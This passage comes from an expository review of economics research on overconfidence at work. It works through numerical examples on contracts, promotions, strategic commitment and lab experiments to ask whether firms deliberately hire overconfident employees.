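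The director loses this benefit if he overestimates more strongly. At 80%, he chooses the same contract as an accurate director. At 90%, he chooses €8,000 for a loss and €275,000 for a win, and the job is worth only €82,000 to him. Competition therefore protects him only if his mistake is modest.

Ability also matters. De la Rosa finds that a firm choosing among equally able applicants prefers the most confident one, as long as he doesn't overrate his other options too. Among equally confident applicants, it prefers the least overconfident, since he is the most able. A firm that sees only an applicant's confidence cannot tell how much of it reflects ability.

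Overestimation can help everyone in a team, because a worker who shares the reward for a joint result usually does too little. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe a model by Gervais and Goldstein in which one team member overrates his own contribution. For example, suppose two partners each earn 100 if a project succeeds. They choose efforts e₁ and e₂ between 0 and 1, and the chance of success is 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂ + 0.4e₁e₂. Each partner's effort costs him 50 times its square.

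If both partners judge their own effort accurately, they choose an effort of 0.5, the project succeeds 40% of the time, and each is left with 27.5. If one of them thinks his own effort counts for 0.36 instead of 0.3, he raises it to 0.57. His partner knows this and raises hers to 0.53, because her work is worth more when he works harder. The project now succeeds 45% of the time, leaving him with 28.8 and her with 31.1. Gervais and Goldstein find that the overconfident partner gains only if he isn't too overconfident.

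### When performance is a matter of opinion

Many jobs have no result as clear as a signed contract. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (Foschi and Santos-Pinto, 2021) models a worker whose output nobody can measure. The firm and the worker each privately judge whether the work was acceptable, the firm more accurately, and the worker's pay depends on what they report.

A firm has a reason to call good work bad if doing so saves it money. The contract therefore has to make the firm lose money when it and the worker disagree about the work, even though the worker doesn't receive that money. An overprecise worker expects the firm to agree with him more often than it will, and Foschi and Santos-Pinto show that this reduces the money lost to disagreement. If the worker's overprecision is moderate, the firm pays less on average and he earns more.

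If he is very overprecise, the firm bets against him here too. Suppose his judgement of his work matches the firm's 70% of the time, but he thinks they match 85% of the time. The firm might pay him €200 extra when they match and deduct €800 when they don't. He expects to gain €50 on average but loses €100. The contracts in the model instead cut his pay mainly when the firm approves of work that he thought poor. They also make his pay depend on his own appraisal of his work, which human-resources textbooks generally advise against.

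Foschi and Santos-Pinto think this might explain why some boards ask chief executives to assess themselves before setting their pay. One of their examples is Grand River Hospital in Ontario, whose board considers the CEO's self-appraisal when deciding performance pay. But the board also looks at the hospital's results and a survey of colleagues' opinions, so it could simply be collecting information.

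### A worker who learns the truth

A worker who gets regular results should eventually discover his mistake, which may end the firm's advantage. In Sautmann's experiment, the difference in employers' profits shrank as employees saw more outcomes. But Fahn and Klein (2023), in *Non-Common Priors, Incentives, and Promotions*, show that learning can also increase that advantage.

Suppose a salesman is either talented or not. A talented one who works hard lands a big client in half of all quarters, and an untalented one never does. Hard work costs him €10,000 a quarter. At the start, he thinks he is talented with probability 80%, while the company correctly puts it at 50%. The company can see how hard he works, so it could pay him €10,000 for it. But it does better to pay him only when he lands a big client, because he overestimates how often that will happen.

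| | He thinks he is talented with probability | The company thinks so with probability | Payment he needs for a big client | Company's expected cost for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 80% | 50% | 25 | 6.3 |
| After two quarters without a big client | 50% | 20% | 40 | 4 |
| After four quarters without one | 20% | 6% | 100 | 2.9 |
| After his first big client | 100% | 100% | 20 | 10 |

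The employee learns correctly from his failures, and his opinion of his own talent moves closer to the company's. But his pay depends on the ratio of his opinion to the company's, which rises from 1.6 to 3.4. After each failure he demands a larger prize, while the company becomes surer that it will never have to pay it. The company's advantage ends only when he succeeds, because both then know that he is talented.

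Failures aren't always good for the company, since they also lower its hopes of winning big clients. In the example, its quarterly profit is higher after two failures than at the start only if a big client is worth less than €15,000 more to it than the salesman's routine work. The salesman must also be willing to work for long periods without pay. Fahn and Klein assume that he doesn't mind risk, but a minimum wage or a need for steady income would limit what the company could do.

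Fahn and Klein use the model to explain the Peter Principle, the tendency of firms to promote people who are good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at. Once the salesman has landed a client, the company can no longer pay him less than it takes to compensate him for his effort. If it makes him a manager, nobody knows whether he is talented at the new job, and he probably overestimates himself again. The company may therefore promote him even if success in sales doesn't predict success in management. It may also keep a colleague in sales who would be a better manager, because he hasn't yet succeeded there and the company can still pay him less. A firm can have simpler reasons to promote its best salespeople, such as rewarding them, but Fahn and Klein's explanation also implies that the link between sales and promotion is strongest for very confident people.

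### Risks that shareholders want and managers avoid

Shareholders who own parts of many companies lose little when one project fails, but a manager's job and reputation depend on a single company. He may therefore turn down projects that shareholders would want. An overprecise manager overestimates how much his information reduces the risk, so he is more willing to take them on.

Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2002), in *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy*, apply this to the choice between acting now and waiting to learn more. Suppose a project costs €5 million and brings in either €10 million or nothing. After an encouraging first study, it has a 70% chance of success. The manager can go ahead now or wait for a second study that will show for certain whether the project will succeed, but a rival may take the opportunity in the meantime. If it does, the company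 keeps its €5 million.

Shareholders want the manager to go ahead at once if there is less than a 57% chance that the opportunity will still be there after the wait. Suppose the manager thinks keeping €5 million is 60% as good as having €10 million. If he reads the first study correctly, he goes ahead at once only when that chance is below 36%, so he waits too often. If he takes the study to mean that success is 78% likely, he decides as the shareholders would. If he is certain of success, he sees no point in waiting and always goes ahead at once.

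| How likely the manager thinks success is after the first study | Goes ahead if the chance that the opportunity survives is below | Shareholders' average loss from bad timing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 36% | €80,000 |
| 78% | 57% | 0 |
| 90% | 83% | €120,000 |
| 100% | 100% | €321,000 |

The average losses are based on the assumption that every chance of survival is equally likely. Under that assumption, an overprecise manager does better for shareholders than an accurate one as long as he thinks success is no more than about 87% likely. Gervais and colleagues find that this gain can outweigh a small difference in skill, so shareholders sometimes prefer a less able manager who is overconfident to a more able one who isn't.

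### When the firm adjusts his pay

In that example, the manager cares only about the company's value, so the company has no way to correct him. The later article by Gervais and colleagues lets the company choose his pay. A new product costs €10 million and is equally likely to bring in €19 million or nothing, so without further information it loses money on average. Good news from the manager's own investigation raises the chance of success to 60% and the expected revenue to €11.4 million.

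Suppose the manager gets a salary of €100,000 if the company does not launch the product, the salary and a bonus if it launches and succeeds, and nothing if it launches and fails. He values each euro of bonus at only 90 cents. If he reads good news correctly, he needs a bonus of €74,000 to risk his salary on a launch. If he is overconfident and thinks success is 65% likely, €60,000 is enough. If the company offered an accurate manager only €60,000, he would never launch, and the company would lose €1.4 million on average each time he had good news.

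A company that sets pay to suit the manager can get the right decision from either an accurate or an overprecise one. Overprecision then only lowers the average cost of his pay, from €102,000 for the accurate manager to €98,000 for one who believes his information is 65% accurate. If he believes it is 80% accurate, the company should cut his salary to €40,000 and offer a bonus of €178,000. This package costs the company €85,000 on average. It is worth €80,000 to the manager, although he thinks it is worth €100,000.

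In this model, the manager can never be too overconfident for the company, at least while his outside options are fixed, because the company can always design a contract that leads him to make the right decisions. The company gains most from his overconfidence when a project has a small chance of a large payoff, when he dislikes risk, and when he is not very skilled. When similar companies compete for him, he benefits from mild overconfidence but is worse off if it is strong, as with the sales director.

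The company's gain disappears if it also overrates his skill. Suppose his good news raises the chance of success only from 50% to 52%, but he thinks the chance is 65%. He launches the product, which costs €10 million but has an expected value of €9.88 million. A well-calibrated manager on the same pay would not have launched it.

### How bold managers reach the top

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, find that a cautious CEO's overconfidence raises the firm's value up to a point and then lowers it, much as in the example about waiting. Overconfident CEOs overcome their caution, but they also sometimes make investments that lose money, and they spend too little on gathering information. Overconfident researchers in the model by Fernandez and colleagues stop too soon for the same reason, because they gather too little information. Goel and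 Thakor conclude that a board should dismiss CEOs who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid.

They also show that overconfident managers are more likely to become CEO. Suppose ten equally able managers each run one project, and the owners promote the one with the best result. Nine choose projects that are equally likely to earn 8 or 12. The tenth underestimates risk and chooses one that is equally likely to earn 5 or 15. Every project earns 10 on average, but the tenth manager is promoted half the time and each of the others less than 6% of the time. The owners can't see how risky the projects were, so they have good reason to credit the best result partly to ability.

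Firms could therefore have many overconfident leaders without looking for them. Whether the owners also gain depends on how overconfident the winner is, and the contest doesn't reliably select a winner with the level of overconfidence they would choose.

### Making a threat believable

Overconfidence can also help a firm by changing what other people do. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, study two informed traders in the same market. An overconfident trader can earn more than his well-calibrated rival, and more than he would if he were well-calibrated himself. They compare this to a market in which two firms choose how much to produce, and a firm would gain if it could commit to producing a lot.

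Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both managers know this, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16. Now suppose one manager believes the price is 15 minus combined output. He produces 6. His rival knows that he will, and cuts her own output to 3 to keep the price from falling further. The price falls to 3, so his firm earns 18 and hers earns 9.

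| Own profit | Rival's manager judges demand correctly | Rival's manager overestimates demand by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager judges demand correctly | 16 | 9 |
| Own manager overestimates demand by 3 | 18 | 10 |

Each firm earns more with the overconfident manager, whatever its rival does. But if both hire such managers, each earns 10 instead of 16. Kyle and Wang find the same problem in some versions of their model, in which two funds choose whom to hire. In such cases, overconfidence can be common in an industry even though every firm would be better off without it.

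The gain depends on the rival knowing that the manager is overconfident. If she thinks he is accurate, she goes on producing 4. He then produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and his firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned with an accurate manager. The gain also depends on the size of his mistake. If he overestimated demand by 6 and she knew it, his firm would earn 16, the same as with an accurate manager, and with a larger mistake it would earn less.

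### Making a plan believable

A leader may need his staff to believe that he will stick to his strategy. *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2012) describes a leader who learns something about the firm's situation and announces a strategy. His staff then act, each with some private information, before the leader learns more and settles the final strategy. Because they know he may change his mind, they prepare partly for the strategy they expect him to choose later, and because they have different information, they prepare for different ones.

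The resolute leader in Bolton and colleagues' model gives too much weight to what he learned first and too little to what he learns later, which is a more specific error than overprecision. His staff can rely on the strategy he announces, so they can work together more easily, but the final strategy suits the circumstances less well.

Suppose, for example, that the errors in the leader's early information, his later information and each employee's information all have a variance of 16. A well-calibrated leader gives his early and later information equal weight. The firm's loss is the sum of the three squared distances listed in the table.

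| Weight the leader gives his early information | Between staff members' actions | Between their actions and the final strategy | Between the final strategy and the best one | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 10 | 11.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A resolute leader, who leans towards his first judgement, does better than a well-calibrated one, but a leader who never changes his mind does worse than both. A contract that rewarded a well-calibrated leader for keeping to his plan would not help, because once the staff had acted, he and the board would both prefer to adopt the better strategy and would renegotiate. The resolute leader avoids this problem because he doesn't want to change the plan.

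The benefit of resoluteness also depends on how much the staff know, and is greatest when they are about as well informed as the leader. Staff who know very little follow his announcement anyway, and staff who know a great deal agree with one another about what he will do. Resoluteness can hurt when the leader's later information comes from watching his staff. If they expect him to ignore them, they stop acting on what they know, so he has less to learn from. This does the most harm to the firm when the staff are well informed.

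Bolton and colleagues give the example of Howard Stringer, who ran Sony when it was promoting Blu-ray discs. Engineers, film studios and retailers wanted to wait until they knew whether the format would succeed, but it could succeed only if they committed to it first. Stringer's determination helped persuade them to do so. It also discouraged people from exploring other technologies and could have tied Sony to a losing one.

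### Which observations would tell these explanations apart?

All of these theories imply that a firm may knowingly employ an overconfident person, so finding many overconfident employees doesn't favour any one of them over the others. Their other predictions differ.

The sales director costs the firm less because his pay depends on results whose likelihood he overrates. That advantage would disappear if he were on a fixed salary. Espitia's manager, however, sets better bonuses for the firm when he overrates his impressions, even if nobody pays him for it. The truck drivers are more like the sales director, since they were paid by the mile and weren't making decisions for the company.

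Risk-taking is harder to separate from Espitia's argument, because both involve overprecision and a manager who would otherwise respond too weakly. In Espitia's model, replacing a well-calibrated manager with an overprecise one should leave the average bonus or budget unchanged and only widen the differences between cases. But if the problem is fear of risk and pay stays the same, the new manager should invest more overall. The firm could also protect the manager from the consequences of failure, for example with a guaranteed salary. Overconfidence would then no longer help a manager who had held back only out of fear for his own pay, but someone who hates telling a subordinate that there will be no bonus would be just as reluctant as before.

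The two explanations also differ on where confident employees will work. Gervais and colleagues expect the most overconfident managers to work for risky, fast-growing firms, on pay that depends heavily on success. Espitia expects confident people in jobs that require frequent adjustment, whether or not the firm is risky.

If firms value overconfidence as a form of commitment, it should matter who knows about it. A rival who doesn't know that a manager is overconfident won't retreat from him, and a leader can't reassure staff who don't know he is resolute. In Espitia's model, only the firm has to know how confident its employee is. Bolton and colleagues also suggest testing whether resolute leaders are most valuable where staff are moderately well informed. Another test is how a leader responds to news that arrives after he has announced a plan. A resolute leader reacts too little to it, while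 the overprecise employee Espitia describes reacts strongly to whatever he privately learns.

Underconfidence may give the clearest evidence for telling these theories apart. In the models of effort, risk and commitment, a firm rarely has a reason to want an underconfident employee. Espitia predicts that a firm should want one wherever employees would otherwise overreact, as with the risk manager who relaxes too far when conditions look safe. If firms preferred underconfident people for those jobs and overconfident people for jobs where employees underreact, that would be hard to explain with the other theories.

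## Do firms in fact choose overconfident people?

If Espitia is right, firms knowingly pick overconfident people for some jobs and underconfident people for others. Economists have tested parts of this idea, mostly in laboratories, where people playing the employer tend to avoid candidates they know to be overconfident. Overconfident people can still end up in good jobs because they choose those jobs or work harder for promotion.

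### Can a firm see how confident someone is?

Espitia assumes that firms can see a candidate's confidence, but the evidence for this is mainly about how quickly employers learn workers' productivity. Overconfidence is harder to detect than productivity because the firm has to compare how sure someone is with how often he is right.

The manager thinks his impressions are right 87.5% of the time, but they are right 80% of the time. Even if he told the CEO honestly how sure he was, and she later learned what every subordinate deserved, she would need to check about 110 of his judgements before she could clearly tell 80% from 87.5%. In Espitia's example, she never learns what they deserved.

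A candidate's manner is also a poor guide to their confidence. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) reviews research on how people signal confidence. An assertive tone is only weakly related to how sure speakers say they are, which itself depends heavily on how the question is phrased. A loud voice and an expansive posture are easy to fake, and if every candidate fakes them, an employer learns nothing from them.

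People may also act confident when it doesn't benefit them. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) found in four experiments and a survey of professional advisers that advisers display overconfidence to promote themselves even when others punish it. A firm could therefore meet many candidates who sound confident without having encouraged them to.

In *The Employer Bias*, Alamaa (2025) studied what employers assume about employees' confidence. At the University of Bologna, 575 participants acted as employees and had four minutes to decode numbers into letters. Alamaa ranked them by score in groups of 18. Each employee then spread 19 units of play money over the ranks they might have, and the rank that got the most counted as their best guess. Another 192 participants acted as employers. Each saw the true ranks of three employees and earned money for correctly guessing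 how those employees had rated themselves.

The employers thought about 70% of the employees had overrated themselves, 20% had underrated themselves and 10% had been accurate. The true figures were 63%, 29% and 8%, so the employers had a fairly good idea of how common overconfidence was. But female employers expected their employees to be about one rank less confident than male employers did, and the men's guesses were closer to the truth on average.

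Half of the employers then learned their employees' self-ratings, and all employers guessed each employee's gender. Employers who learned that an employee had underrated themselves were 18 percentage points more likely to guess that the person was a woman, and those who learned that an employee had overrated themselves were 11 points less likely to do so. By Alamaa's figures, women were about 56% of the employees who underrated themselves and 47% of those who overrated themselves, in a sample that was half female. Employers were therefore right about the direction of the gender difference but overestimated its size roughly threefold.

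Sautmann warned that employers who cannot observe confidence might infer it from gender. Alamaa's results suggest that they would rely on gender too much. But the employers in her experiment did not have to hire or promote anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would want an overconfident employee.

### Choosing between a modest and an overconfident candidate

Thoma (2013), in *Is Underconfidence Favored over Overconfidence?*, did make employers choose. She recruited 216 people in Munich, most of them students, who spent five minutes solving visual puzzles from an intelligence test. In each session she ranked 16 of them from 1 to 8, two to a rank, and they guessed their ranks. The other eight acted as employers. Each employer chose between two candidates of the same rank, knowing only how many ranks too high or too low each candidate had guessed.

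The two candidates had to have the same rank because good performers have more room to underrate themselves and poor performers have more room to overrate themselves. If their ranks could differ, an employer might have chosen the modest candidate simply because he was probably better at the puzzles.

In one version, 32 employers bet on which candidate would do better in another round of puzzles, and won €5 if they were right. In the other version, 40 employers decided which candidate should receive €5, although for 16 of them the choice was hypothetical. The employers chose one candidate from each pair on a list of possible pairs.

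| Pair of candidates | Bet on the more modest one | Gave €5 to the more modest one |
|---|---|---|
| One overrates himself by 1 rank, the other underrates himself by 1 | 63% | 65% |
| One overrates himself by 2 ranks, the other underrates himself by 2 | 75% | 88% |
| One overrates himself by 1 rank, the other is accurate | 72% | 90% |
| One is accurate, the other underrates himself by 1 rank | 53% | 5% |
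| One is accurate, the other underrates himself by 2 ranks | 41% | 8% |

When they were giving money away, employers strongly preferred accurate people, and they preferred underconfident people to overconfident ones. When they were betting, about half of them preferred someone who underrated himself by one rank to someone accurate. They mostly explained that the modest candidate would try harder in the next round, while the overconfident one would rest on his high opinion of himself. In fact, the two were equally likely to win. With so few employers, the 63% in the first row is not significantly different from an even split, but the 75% in the second row is.

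Moore and Bazerman describe experiments with the opposite result. Tenney, Logg and Moore told some people that they had done very well on a maths test, to make them more confident before a second one, and told others that they had done poorly. The two groups did equally well on the second test. Observers who knew that the researchers had assigned the groups at random still bet on the confident group, and lost money.

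The most likely reason for the difference is that Thoma's employers knew which candidates had been wrong about themselves. Confidence seems to appeal to people until they learn that it is mistaken. This fits poorly with Espitia's model, in which the firm knows that the candidate misjudges his information and hires him anyway. Thoma's experiment doesn't refute the theory, because the candidates were solving puzzles, which left no conflict of interest for overconfidence to correct, and they were wrong about their rank, not about how far to trust a signal. But a real employer who shared the dislike that Thoma found would need a fairly strong reason to hire an overconfident candidate.

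### Winning promotions by working harder

A firm can end up with overconfident managers without wanting them, if overconfident people are more likely to win promotions. In Goel and Thakor's model, they win by taking more risk. *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?* (Santos-Pinto, 2022) studies a contest in which they win by working harder.

Two equally productive workers compete for one promotion. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the one with the higher output is promoted. One worker overestimates how much his effort produces. The other correctly estimates how much hers produces and knows about his mistake.

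Suppose, for example, that the cost of effort rises with its square and that the difference in luck follows a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation equals the effort that two accurate workers would choose, which we can call 100.

| He multiplies the value of his effort by | His effort | Rival's effort | Chance of winning he expects | His actual chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (underconfident) | 74 | 97 | 35% | 41% |
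| 1 (correct) | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 113 | 99 | 64% | 55% |
| 1.4 | 115 | 99 | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 106 | 100 | 87% | 53% |
| 3 | 86 | 99 | 94% | 45% |

A slightly overconfident worker tries harder because he thinks each hour of work improves his chances of winning more than it does. The firm gains, since his rival reduces her effort by much less than he raises his. A very overconfident worker thinks he is so far ahead that extra work would hardly change the result, so he works less than his rival and is likely to lose. The firm then gets less total effort than it would from two workers who judge themselves accurately.

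Santos-Pinto's proposition implies that a worker becomes the likely loser as soon as further overconfidence starts to reduce his effort. In this example, his effort starts to fall at an overconfidence factor of about 1.4, but he remains the likely winner up to about 2.3, so the proposition seems to place the switch too early.

Whether an overconfident worker wins also depends on what he is wrong about. If he wrongly thinks he has a head start over his rival but judges the value of his effort correctly, he always works less than she does and is likely to lose. An underconfident worker is likely to lose whether he underrates his starting position or the value of his effort. A firm that promotes on output will therefore tend to pass over underconfident people who are as good as their rivals, even if it has no preference against them.

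Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes*, also let workers learn by working. Two workers have abilities that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One overestimates his ability, and in the main example he expects it to be 0.67 on average instead of 0.5. Output depends on ability multiplied by effort, so he also overestimates what his effort achieves. The firm works out each worker's ability from his output and promotes the one who will be more productive in the next job. Productivity in that job depends on ability and on the skills gained through effort.

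In the example, the overconfident worker chooses an effort of 0.324 and his rival chooses 0.308. The extra effort gives him an advantage in skills of about 0.03, so he wins the promotion unless her ability exceeds his by more than that. He wins 53% of the time but expects to win 70% of the time.

| | Overconfident worker | Accurate worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Average ability if promoted | 0.656 | 0.677 |
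| Average productivity if promoted | 1.305 | 1.294 |

The overconfident worker is less able on average when he wins promotion, because he can win with slightly less ability than his rival. But the firm is still right to promote him, since the skills he has gained more than make up for the difference.

The overconfident worker can easily lose this advantage. If workers learn a quarter as much from effort, his chance of promotion falls to 51%, and he ends up slightly worse off than his rival because he works harder. If ability and effort are substitutes, so that effort adds the same amount to output whatever a worker's ability, both work equally hard and overconfidence makes no difference.

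Bastani and colleagues use the model to explain why women, who are less overconfident on average, win fewer promotions. They cite an estimate by Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure that men's overconfidence accounts for 5% to 11% of the gender gap in top jobs. This suggests that overconfidence has a modest effect on who reaches the top.

These promotion models are about people who overestimate their ability or what their effort achieves, whereas Espitia's argument needs people who overestimate how good their information is. In the model by Bastani and colleagues, a worker who was right about his average ability but too sure of it would work as hard as a rival with accurate beliefs. Because all abilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, his incentive depends only on what he believes his average ability to be. Contests of this kind would therefore fill the top of a firm with people who think too highly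 of themselves, but these people may or may not overreact to what they learn.

### Are people in different jobs differently confident?

Espitia expects people to be more confident in jobs such as sales and recruiting than in jobs such as auditing and compliance. Schulz and Thöni (2016), in *Overconfidence and Career Choice*, come fairly close to testing this, although they studied students. They asked 711 first-year students in Zurich and St. Gallen to guess the years of five historical events and then their own rank among the participants, on a scale of 1 to 12. The students earned more for better answers and for guessing their rank correctly.

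On average, students placed themselves 0.44 ranks too high, and 55% thought they were in the top half. Students of political science, law, economics and business overrated themselves by between 0.8 and 1.4 ranks. Humanities students underrated themselves by 0.8 ranks, and students of natural science and medicine did so slightly. The fields did not differ significantly in how well students answered the questions. Women were about 1.5 ranks less confident than men, but the differences between fields were similar for men and women.

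The students had spent only a few weeks or months in their fields. Except in natural science, those who had been there longer were generally no more confident than those who had just arrived. The differences in confidence between fields therefore seem to come from who chooses each field, not from what they experience there. The students made that choice before any employer had selected them.

However, fields of study do not match Espitia's list of jobs very well. A business graduate may go into marketing or auditing, and a lawyer may end up in compliance. By Espitia's reasoning, some of these graduates should be among the most confident employees and others among the least. The quiz could also have made political science students look more overconfident than other students, because they may think they know more about twentieth-century history than they do.

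Lazear (2016) explains how people who choose their own jobs can end up overconfident in them, even if their estimates of their abilities were right on average before they chose. Suppose someone would be equally good at sales and accounting, but independently misjudges his ability in each by 10 points, with overrating and underrating equally likely. He takes the job he thinks he would be better at. Three times out of four he has overrated himself in at least one of the two, so he takes a job in which he overrates himself. One time in four he has underrated himself in both. On average he overrates himself by 5 points in the job he takes. If he misjudged himself by only 2 points, he would overrate himself by 1 on average.

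Lazear therefore predicts more overconfidence in occupations where it is harder for people to estimate their ability, and finds this in two large American surveys. It may well be harder for people to predict how good they will be at sales or recruiting than at auditing. In that case, Lazear and Espitia predict the same pattern for different reasons, and we could not tell which of them is right from a survey that found salespeople more confident than auditors.

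An experiment in *Choosing Complexity* (2026) also points to self-selection. Participants took a reasoning test and guessed their scores. Those who overestimated were more likely to choose complex tasks, which differed from simpler ones in pay and chance of success. Overconfident people may therefore apply for demanding jobs more often, whatever employers want.

None of these studies separates firms' choices from workers' choices. To do that, researchers would have to compare the people a firm hired with the applicants it rejected for the same job. If firms want overconfident salespeople, the people they hire should trust their own information more than equally able applicants they reject do.

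### New information or old beliefs?

Espitia cites the finance chiefs' narrow forecasts as evidence that firms employ overconfident people, but a narrow forecast can also come from too much faith in an old belief.

The difference matters a lot to a firm. In the earlier example about project returns, two people reported the same narrow range, but one overrated his own estimate and the other underrated how much projects vary. Suppose both are reluctant to change the size of an investment, so they want to change it only 80% as much as the firm does. If the estimate rises by 1 point, the firm wants the investment to rise by 0.5.

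| Who decides | Weight given to the estimate | Rise in investment for each point | Firm's expected loss from the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated employee | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Employee who overrates his estimate | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.9 |
| Employee who thinks projects hardly vary | 0.2 | 0.16 | 23.1 |

The ideal employee would give his own estimate a weight of 0.625. An employee who overrates its accuracy gives it more weight than that, while one who thinks projects hardly vary gives it too little, which makes the firm's problem much worse. Both make narrow forecasts, so a firm that hired people for narrow forecasts could get either.

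An employee who overrates his own information may react too little to other people's. Moore and Bazerman point out that overprecise leaders trust their intuition and see less need to listen to advisers. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) notes that researchers have linked overconfidence in financial markets to overreaction to private information and underreaction to public information.

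The same mistake can cause both errors. Suppose an adviser now estimates that the project will return 6%, and her estimate is as accurate as the employee's. A well-calibrated employee, who expected 15% after his own estimate, lowers this to 12%. An employee who overrated his own estimate expected 18%, and he lowers this only to 16%. He gives the adviser's estimate half the weight it deserves, even if he judges its accuracy correctly, because he thinks he already knows more than he does.

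This doesn't arise in Espitia's model, where the employee receives one signal and decides once, but it matters for the job predictions. A broker or a marketing manager must often adjust to outside conditions, and much of what they need to know is public or arrives gradually. A manager who trusts his first reading of the market too much would adjust too far at first and then too little. An overconfident employee should therefore suit a firm best where he makes separate decisions, such as setting one subordinate's bonus, each based mainly on something only he has seen.

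### Why is overconfidence so common?

Espitia suggests that overconfidence is widespread partly because firms often have a use for it. The rival explanation is that people are overconfident to begin with and feedback does not correct them.

The evidence for the rival explanation is stronger. Most of the first-year students thought they were in the top half before starting a career. The truck drivers and store managers stayed overconfident despite frequent, accurate reports on their performance. A firm that ignored confidence would therefore still employ many overconfident people.

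The store managers' records also give a rough test of whether firms deliberately keep overconfident people. If the chain preferred them, overconfidence should be more common among longer-serving managers, unless experience also made managers more realistic. Huffman and colleagues found about as much overconfidence when they included less experienced managers. Overconfident truck drivers did stay longer, but because they chose not to quit.

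Firms also have little reason to look for overconfidence. In Espitia's model, overconfidence recovers only a few per cent of the value of an employee's information unless he badly underreacts. Differences between candidates in ability, experience or honesty are probably worth far more, so a firm that chose well on these would seldom have reason to consider confidence too.

On the other hand, a firm doesn't have to measure confidence to select for it. A CEO might notice that one manager's bonuses reflect differences in performance better than another's, and leave the decisions to him. She would be choosing an overconfident manager without knowing it. The rival explanation also doesn't account for why firms put up with overconfident people if their mistakes are expensive, as Barrero's estimates imply. Espitia's model could explain this, because a CEO has no reason to replace a moderately overconfident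 manager or correct his beliefs if he sets better bonuses than a well-calibrated one with the same wishes.

The model therefore explains why firms tolerate moderate overconfidence more convincingly than why there is so much of it. Selection by firms and poor use of feedback lead to the most clearly different predictions in jobs where employees tend to overreact. If firms choose people as Espitia describes, overconfidence should be rarer among those hired for such jobs than among applicants, whereas if it persists only because people use feedback poorly, it should be about as common in both groups.
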